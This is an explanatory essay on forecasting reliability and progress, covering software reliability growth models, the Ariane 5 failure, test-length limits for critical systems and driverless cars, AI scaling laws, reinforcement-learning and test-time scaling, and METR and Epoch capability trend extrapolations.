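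New features add faults too. If engineers add a feature with five faults to the first example after its 15th repair, the failure rate rises from 0.05 to 0.1. The engineers chose this structural break, but a growth curve fitted to past failures won't reflect it until new failures occur. A forecaster who knows about the feature can model the new code separately, although this doesn't cover failures caused by interactions between the old and new code.

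### The operational profile and Ariane 5

A program can also become less reliable even if nobody changes its code. *Function Based Nonlinear Least Squares and Application to Jelinski--Moranda Software Reliability Model* (2011) lists another assumption of the model, that each fault is as likely to appear in testing as in real use. This holds only if the tests match the system's operational profile, which is the set of inputs and conditions it meets in use and how often each occurs. John Musa of Bell Laboratories developed methods for recording these profiles so that testers could reproduce them.

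The test profile also determines which faults testers repair. Suppose a fault causes 0.01 failures an hour while a certain function is running, but testers use that function only 5% of the time. After 1,000 hours of testing, they have a 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, chance of having found the fault. If they had used the function constantly, they would almost certainly have found the fault. A customer who relies on that function therefore gets a program that is much less reliable than it was in testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that no method could convert a growth forecast for one environment into a forecast for another.

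The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the best-known example. Its engineers reused Ariane 4's software for the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's position and motion. One part of this software aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed it to keep running in case a countdown stopped and restarted, but this served no purpose on Ariane 5.

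This part converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always fitted. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the value became too large. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

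Ariane 4 never reached a very high horizontal velocity early in flight, so p(i) for that condition was zero in the earlier formula, Y = Σ p(i) · q(i). Its flights therefore provided no evidence about q(i), how well the software performed in that condition. On Ariane 5, p(i) was close to 1. No growth model fitted to Ariane 4's failures could have predicted Ariane 5's failure, but a test using Ariane 5's planned trajectory could have revealed it before the flight.

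### How long must a system run without failing?

Testers can avoid relying on a growth curve by leaving the final version alone and seeing how long it runs without failing. If it fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt). To support a claim that the rate is below λ with 95% confidence, the tester needs a run so long that a program with rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

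e^(−λt) = 0.05

t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

A claim of less than one failure in 1,000 hours therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free hours of testing, or four months on one machine. If the program fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 hours in total. That total applies only if nobody repairs the fault, because the hours before a repair were spent testing a different program.

Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculate that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. To support a claim that a system meets the requirement, engineers would need to test it for three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

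Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked whether repairing faults during a test could shorten it. They used failure data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected for NASA from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.077% over the six recorded stages of repair. Butler and Finelli fitted a line on which each repair divides the failure probability by about four. To have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

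The line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but testers would have to wait an average of 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to cause a failure. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even the fitted line was optimistic, because it drops by three-quarters with each repair, while the last three recorded repairs to the first program each cut its failure probability by only about a third.

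Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement would be 1.3 years. A flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real use.

Another proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail independently, at least two will fail together at a rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for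 every team, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail on the same input. Using several versions still helps, but measuring how rarely they fail together would again require impossibly long tests.

Extremely reliable software can still exist. According to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that operators can confirm such reliability only after a great deal of use, when the public has already taken the risk. One solution is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, a claim that engineers can support with about 30,000 failure-free demands. The plant then needs separate safety systems to reduce the remaining risk.

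### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same mathematics to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (ln(20) divided by the 2013 rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles for the test to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer.

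| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to support that rate | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Less serious crashes are more common, so evidence about them arrives first. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January of that year. They found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same areas. That distance is enough to detect such a large difference, but deaths are much rarer. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the 2013 national average would have a 54% chance of driving that far without causing one. Comparing the taxis with human drivers in the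 same areas also matters, because the national average includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, a very different operational profile from that of city taxis.

The human benchmark can change as well. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle designs.

Disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software, are far more common than crashes, so they provide enough data for growth models. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied several models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They checked the forecasts against later events, recalibrated the forecasts, and concluded that the method could help companies plan their tests.

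*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to doubt that a growth model fitted to disengagements can show that a car is safe. Safety drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger. As the software improves, they may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall partly because drivers have stopped noticing problems. A company that wants a lower figure can also discourage its drivers from taking over. Even with perfect records, a downward trend over many versions doesn't guarantee that the latest update was an improvement. If the update made the car much worse, the growth model would go on predicting few failures until the next one happened.

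### Do miles on old software count?

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini agreed with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but emphasised this condition in a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Companies, however, update the software throughout testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them, and that each new version needs some road testing. If a company updated its software every month, 100 cars driving at the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed would cover less than 2 million miles on each version.

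Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues propose a less wasteful answer called conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a set of probabilities based on earlier evidence, and update it with test results. Engineers rarely know enough to justify a complete prior. They might know only that they are 90% confident they have met a design goal, perhaps because the car has a simple, separately checked system that can stop it safely. The method uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the car among all those that fit this limited knowledge.

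Suppose the goal is a death rate ε, 100 times lower than the human rate p. The worst case puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly ε and the other 10% just above p. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

odds = (0.9/0.1) × e^((p − ε)n)

Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1. If the engineers are already 90% confident of having met the goal, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the test has to improve them by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If the engineers are only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the test has to improve them by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The saving compared with 275 million miles therefore comes entirely from the evidence for the engineers' initial 90% confidence.

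For an updated car, the method also needs the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table shows how many more miles the new version must drive without a death if the old one has already driven 69 million.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Old miles count in full only if the engineers are certain that the update did no harm. A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the number the new version must drive because, in the worst case, the old version was almost perfect and the update ruined it. The old version's clean record makes this case more likely, since it is evidence that the old version was excellent. Beyond a certain point, more miles on the old version therefore increase the number of miles the new one needs.

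The last row requires 170 million miles, although a new car assessed from scratch needs only 69 million. The smaller figure relies on engineers having 90% confidence that the car being tested has met the design goal. In the two-version calculation, they have that confidence only in the old car, and their 80% confidence in the comparison gives them less reason to trust the new one. If the evidence for the safe-stop system applies equally to the new version, they can include it and need fewer miles.

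The result depends heavily on whether engineers can justify a 99% rather than an 80% chance that an update is harmless. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar problem. If someone starts with no knowledge of how often a method succeeds and then sees it succeed n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three harmless updates in a row would give 80%, but reaching 99% would take 98 harmless updates in a row. Engineers would also have to know that each update was harmless, and road tests are too short to measure differences in death rates between versions. Simulations and repeated tests of old problems can provide some of the evidence, if they cover the situations in which an update might do harm.

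The conservative method also can't support any claim stricter than the design goal, however far the car drives. It treats each mile as an independent trial, an assumption that may be false if the same difficult junction appears on many trips. It also requires much more driving once deaths occur. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after 43 deaths, a car would need about 79 billion miles to support a claim that its death rate is 20% below the human rate, compared with 5 billion under the classical method.

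The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether a car should intervene to avoid danger. The software can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real hazard. If the log records only that a failure happened, an assessor doesn't know which kind it was. Salako and Muhammad show that even deliberately cautious assumptions about the missing detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

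Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release cars in stages, with each stage limited by the evidence so far. This replaces a claim about the car's whole life with a forecast for a short period. Another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives the probability that the next t miles will be failure-free as t₀/(t₀ + t), for an observer who has seen t₀ failure-free miles and has no prior knowledge. After 19 million miles without a death, there would be a 95% chance of driving another million without one. The company could then let the fleet drive that million before reassessing it, as long as the software stays the same.

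## How far do AI scaling laws carry when the training method changes?

AI developers often need a forecast before the system exists. Training a large language model is too expensive to repeat for every new idea, so they train many small models and extrapolate. The forecast depends on the large model behaving like a bigger version of the small ones.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. The model has N parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and it trains on D tokens. The compute for a training run, C, is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, which is about 6ND for most language models. The training loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability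 of 1/8 has a loss of ln(8), or about 2.1.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

The most widely used scaling law for loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. Developers train small models with many combinations of N and D, then find the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit the results.

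With a fixed computing budget C, a larger model has to train on less text. The loss is lowest when shifting a little computing power between model size N and amount of text D no longer reduces it, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Because C = 6ND, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), while the loss above E falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Suppose α and β are both 0.3. The part of the loss above E then falls as C^(−0.15), so it halves each time computing power grows a hundredfold. If a developer's best models at three budgets, each 100 times the last, have losses of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1, the improvements are 0.8 and 0.4. The next improvement should be 0.2, which gives a forecast loss of 1.9 for a model trained with 100 times more computing power than any so far. If the improvements keep halving, the loss approaches 1.7, which is the estimate of E.

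OpenAI used far smaller training runs to forecast the loss and coding score of GPT-4, released in 2023. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes the coding forecast. OpenAI measured the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It then fitted a power law to the results and extrapolated to GPT-4. The company also noted that success on a single problem could fall as models grew, even though the average improved smoothly.

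A scaling curve is specific to one training method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as regularities "measured over a controlled experimental family" rather than universal physical laws.

### Why did the early laws disagree?

Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They recommended using most additional computing power (C) to train larger models, with the number of parameters growing as about C^0.73. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, each as about C^0.5. The table shows what each rule recommends for 100 times more computing power, starting from a model with a billion parameters.

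| | Starting model | Kaplan's rule | Hoffmann's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 29 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 69 billion | 200 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 2.4 | 20 |

If the starting model is the one with a loss of 2.5 in the earlier example, the formula gives a loss of 2.12 under Kaplan's rule and 2.10 under Hoffmann's. Despite this small difference, a developer following Hoffmann's rule could reach 2.12 with 28% less computing power. The model would also have less than a third as many parameters, so it would be much cheaper to run. By setting α and β equal, the example assumes that Hoffmann's rule is correct.

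Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that developers who followed Kaplan's rule trained early language models on too little text. They also report that in 2024 Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement over this rule to choices such as how to count parameters, how slowly to raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at the start of training, and whether to tune the settings separately for each model size. These choices affect small models most.

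Researchers disagree about whether a model's parameter count should include the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. With 50,000 tokens and 512 numbers for each, the table holds about 26 million parameters, half of a 51-million-parameter model. In a model with 10 billion parameters and 4,000 numbers for each token, the table is only 2% of the total. The larger model therefore has about 195 times as many parameters with the table included, but about 380 times as many without it. Someone who leaves the table out will conclude that the number of parameters has to grow faster.

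Lourie and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by fitting scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checking them on models with up to 268 million. Six ways of counting parameters all produced reasonable laws. This is consistent with the earlier explanation, because two laws can both fit well and still lead to different recommended model sizes.

The most important factor was the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. When the team tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 16 combinations the law was unreliable, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

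Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within a small margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Trying so few settings makes small models look worse than they are, which exaggerates the benefit of size. If poor settings raised the first loss in the earlier example from 3.3 to 3.4, the same method would give an E of 1.78 instead of 1.7.

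A thorough search is practical with models of 4 million parameters. If data grow in step with parameters, 65,536 such runs use as much compute as one run with a billion parameters.

Even good tuning doesn't make long extrapolations safe. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent sets of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely. This can affect design decisions. The team compared two placements for normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. The design that did worse at every size they tested was predicted to overtake the other in much larger models if each had its own E, but not if both had the same E. They preferred the design that did better in the tests, partly because it was also easier to tune.

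### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

Users care whether a model can answer questions or write working programs, which is harder to forecast than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. In 18 of them (39%), performance closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. In the others, performance got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend. The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't the probability that a forecast for another task will succeed.

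Small changes to the set-up can also alter the trend. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, where three followed a different pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance repeatedly changed direction in one study but improved steadily in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. In another case, a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

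The text used to measure loss can also affect which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text and tested them on questions about conversations. Models trained on one collection seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but the other collection seemed better when they measured loss on computer code. Only the text used to measure loss differed, since the models and their answers were the same.

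A 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues seems to point the other way. According to the 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues, Mayilvahanan's group found that models with the same training data and the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, settings, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues checked this on several tasks for the two normalisation designs, and models of both designs fell on the same curve.

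The two findings are compatible because that curve can have any shape. If every model with a loss above 2.0 fails a task and every model below it succeeds, a developer with results only from models above 2.0 cannot forecast the jump. But if a new architecture reaches any given loss with less computing power, the developer can still expect it to need less computing power to succeed at the task. Loss can therefore show which architecture is better without reliably predicting what the resulting model will do. New training data can change the curve itself, and the reversed comparison between the two web collections involved that change.

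Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, argue that task performance is more predictable than its reputation suggests. They left loss out of the calculation and modelled accuracy, Q, directly from computing power:

−ln(Q) = K/C^α

K and α are constants fitted separately for each task. If α is 0.15 and a model scores 25%, a hundredfold increase in computing power halves −ln(Q) and raises the score to 50%. Further hundredfold increases raise it to 71% and then 84%. The formula can therefore describe a score that rises quickly in the middle and slows near 100%. For multiple-choice tests, the team first adjusted the scores for guessing.

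Researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted a formula for benchmark scores to the runs that used less computing power, and tested it on runs that used up to 6.7 times more. Across 12 benchmarks, the forecasts missed by two percentage points on average. The worst average error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers forecast the loss first and then converted it into a score, the errors were about three times as large, because mistakes in the two steps add up.

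The conditions on these results explain much of the contrast with the 39%. The team fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so the formula can't forecast when an ability will first appear. They also kept the training method fixed and, in this test, used 20 tokens per parameter throughout. When they trained on web text alone, without the code and mathematics in their usual mixture, scores on coding and mathematics stayed near chance, though scores on general question answering still followed the formula.

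### Reinforcement learning

Most recent language models are trained further after they learn to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Neither N nor D in the original law measures how much of this training a model has had. The data also change during training, because they are the model's own attempts.

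This stage used to be small. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that it took only 3.75% as much computing power as pre-training, the text-prediction stage, for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for its o3 model as for o1. To forecast the results, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

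R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value and R_max is the ceiling it approaches. C here includes only the computing power used for reinforcement learning. When C reaches C_mid, the model has made half of its total gain. If b is 2, it has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid, so training beyond that point adds little.

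The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor. They then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the results closely followed the forecast. A larger model also followed its curve when they extended training from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. They measured success on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training data, which were new to the model but similar in kind to those it had trained on. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points for the curve's ceiling.

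This accuracy depended on choosing a stable training recipe. Some recipes became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and a smooth curve fitted to the earlier results can't predict that. Some changes to stable recipes, such as rescaling the scores within each batch of attempts differently, mainly affected how fast the model improved. Others changed its performance ceiling, which rose from an estimated 52% to 61% when the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer.

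A recipe with a higher ceiling can score worse at first. When Khatri and colleagues let a model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly early on but eventually reached a higher score. Suppose one recipe has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and another has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 2,000. If both start from zero and b is 2, the first scores 25% after 1,000 GPU-hours and the second 12%. After 10,000, they score about 50% and 58%, so a developer who compared only the early scores would choose the wrong recipe.

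The effects of separate changes don't simply add up, either. More precise arithmetic helped the early recipe a lot. Once the team had improved the rest of the recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped again with the larger one. So a gain measured in one recipe doesn't reliably predict the gain in another.

Another test shows how little a close fit to early results can tell us about later training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale of computing power. Over the first 200 training steps, both fitted very well and were often almost indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power used. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped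 curve predicts.

The paper also derives both formulas as approximations to the same theoretical process over a limited range, so close early fits were expected and couldn't show which formula would work later. Forecasts held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their main curve only to results on problems from the collection they trained on, which is an easier test.

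The longest extrapolation comes from computer games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two games and tested their forecasts with 10 and 100 times more computing power than they had used to fit them. The agents' average game scores were hard to extrapolate, because a game may give many points for one skill and few for the next. The team extrapolated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, more successfully. They calculated these ratings by comparing two agents' scores on the same level and counting the higher score as a win.

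At 100 times the computing power, the forecast was 80 Elo points too high in both games. An agent as good as the forecast would outscore the real one about 61% of the time. This is a moderate error for such a long extrapolation, but Elo only compares agents with each other and doesn't measure whether an agent can complete a particular part of the game.

In one of the games, the best model size also shifted from larger to smaller and back as training continued. Agents first learned to fight enemies, and larger models did better. They then learned to enter a dungeon, which brought larger rewards, and stopped fighting. Smaller models did better at this stage, probably because the agents were replacing one skill with another and a small model could practise more on the same budget. With more training, larger models led again. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may be no single scaling law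 for all reinforcement learning tasks.

### More computation for each answer

Developers can also spend more computing power after training, each time the model answers a question. It can reason for longer, search through partial solutions or make several attempts. Repeated attempts are the easiest to model. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

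1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula doesn't work with the average success rate on a benchmark. Suppose a model solves half the problems 10% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, so the formula would give 99% of problems solved after 100 attempts. The model would actually solve only about 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the half it never solves. A forecaster therefore needs to know how success rates vary between problems, which is hard to estimate from a few samples when successes are rare.

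*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests forecasts of how often a model succeeds at least once in many attempts, comparing them with results from 10,000 samples. Existing methods, given 10 to 1,000 samples, were badly wrong for large numbers of attempts. One extended a straight line on logarithmic scales and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Another consistently predicted rates that were too low.

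Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added repeated attempts to the original scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the loss on a task, based on the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the last term is a constant and the formula reduces to the original law. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to generate each token, so k attempts take about 2Nk operations per token. A model with half as many parameters can therefore make twice as many attempts with the same amount of computation.

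The table compares two models from their experiments that had the same training and answering budgets. Each model is scored on predicting the last word of a passage, and any correct attempt counts as a success.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 455 million | 9 billion | about 20 | 2 | 27.3% |
| 37 million | 115 billion | about 3,100 | 27 | 49.9% |

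Hoffmann's rule favors the larger model because it gives the lowest loss for a single attempt on a given training budget. When the compute used for answering is also counted, the best model is much smaller and trained for much longer. Developers were already training smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 290 tokens per parameter.

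Roberts and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting them to 85 ordinary models and then training 21 small ones for much longer. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The formula above had an average error of 2.8%, and a second version that modelled accuracy directly had an error of 8.4%. Both were somewhat too optimistic. After further training on specific tasks, the best number of tokens per parameter was somewhat lower, but still higher than Hoffmann's rule recommends.

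Counting any correct attempt as a success also assumes that someone can recognise the correct one. A programmer can often do this by running tests, but a person who asks for medical advice can't tell which of 27 answers is right. The test of repeated attempts also doesn't cover models that reason for longer within a single attempt. The benefit of longer reasoning depends partly on how developers trained the model to reason.

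### Which parts have to be measured again?

Some changes to the training method leave the fitted curve intact, while others change its constants or add an input it doesn't include. The table shows what a forecaster can still use in each case.

| Change | What still applies | What needs new measurements |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters and data, same method | The whole curve, over a moderate range | Nothing, until the forecast reaches far beyond the data |
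| A different balance of parameters and data | The formula for loss | Nothing, if the small runs covered similar balances |
| A new architecture, same data | The link between loss and ability | The constants in the formula for loss |
| New training data | Often the general form of the curve | The constants and the link between loss and ability |
| A new reinforcement learning recipe | Often the S shape | The speed and the ceiling |
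| Reinforcement learning or repeated attempts for the first time | The curve for the original training | A new curve or an extra term |

The link between loss and ability thus stays the same when the architecture changes, but not when the data changes. This helps a developer who knows which kind of change is coming, but real projects often make several improvements at once. A new model may have a new architecture, better data and more reinforcement learning, and developers can't tell from its final score alone how much each contributed.

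Even a single change can be hard to classify from one small run. In the earlier example, E is 1.7 and a small model has a loss of 2.5. If a new method lowers that loss to 2.42, it may have made each unit of computing power twice as effective, which multiplies the loss above E by 2^(−0.15), or 0.90. Or it may have lowered E by 0.08. With 10,000 times more computing power, the old method would reach a loss of 1.90. The new one would reach 1.88 if it saves computing power, but 1.82 if it lowers E.

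A second run with 100 times the computing power of the small one would help distinguish the explanations, which predict losses of 2.06 and 2.02. The developer could tell them apart only if tuning and random variation between runs changed the loss by much less than 0.04. Neither result would give a date for the larger model, because the formulas include computing power but not time.

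## Is the record of AI progress long and stable enough to extrapolate?

Forecasters need a dated record of past progress to predict when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. A single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, rarely provides a long record because it distinguishes between models' abilities for only a few years. Early models all score near 0% if the tasks are hard, and later models all score near 100% if they are easy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Epoch AI, a research institute, have each built a longer record.

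### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR uses test results to estimate an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it. To measure this, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time. Each model then attempts each task several times.

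METR (2026) describes the curve it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The odds of success are then 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, 1 to 1 on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If β were 0.5, that horizon would be less than four minutes.

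A one-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for an hour, since models usually finish much faster than people. The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task METR tests. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

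### How Epoch combines benchmarks

Epoch's index doesn't use human working times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 2 scores 50% and one with a capability of 2.55 scores 75%. The method works because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. If those models score much lower on one benchmark than on another, the one with the lower scores must be harder. Researchers can then compare a new model tested only on the hard benchmark with an old one tested only on the easy benchmark.

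Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same approach on a different numerical scale. Reducing a model to one number hides some differences. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues also found a rough conversion to METR's measure:

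horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

A yearly rise of 0.55 multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The conversion explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. However, both measures rise over time and cover many of the same models, so they would correlate even if they measured somewhat different abilities.

Extending the line by three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which converts to about 1,900 hours of human work, or roughly a working year. It's a long extrapolation, because METR's tests at the time contained no task longer than 30 hours.

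### Has progress sped up?

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, with new estimates of the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The table extrapolates from that figure using the doubling times for three periods.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
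|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4 times | 93 hours | February 2027 |

After one year, the fastest trend gives a horizon almost five times as long as the slowest. The starting point is about as uncertain, since the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. But forecast dates for a 167-hour horizon, about a month of work, differ by less than 18 months because exponential growth soon makes up a large difference in level.

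METR gives no confidence interval for its estimate of the doubling time since 2024, which is based on few models and less than two years of data. If errors in forecasting time horizons follow the same formula as errors in forecasting technology costs, uncertainty about the trend would account for at least half of the error variance in a forecast two years ahead.

Epoch's method also points to faster growth from about the spring of 2024. Ho and colleagues score the capability of GPT-4 (March 2023) at 1.60, GPT-4o (May 2024) at 1.77, and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 2.65. Capability therefore rose by 0.17 in the first 14 months and by 0.88 in the next 15. The first rate is far below the overall average of 0.55 a year, so some of the later speed may be recovery from an unusually slow year.

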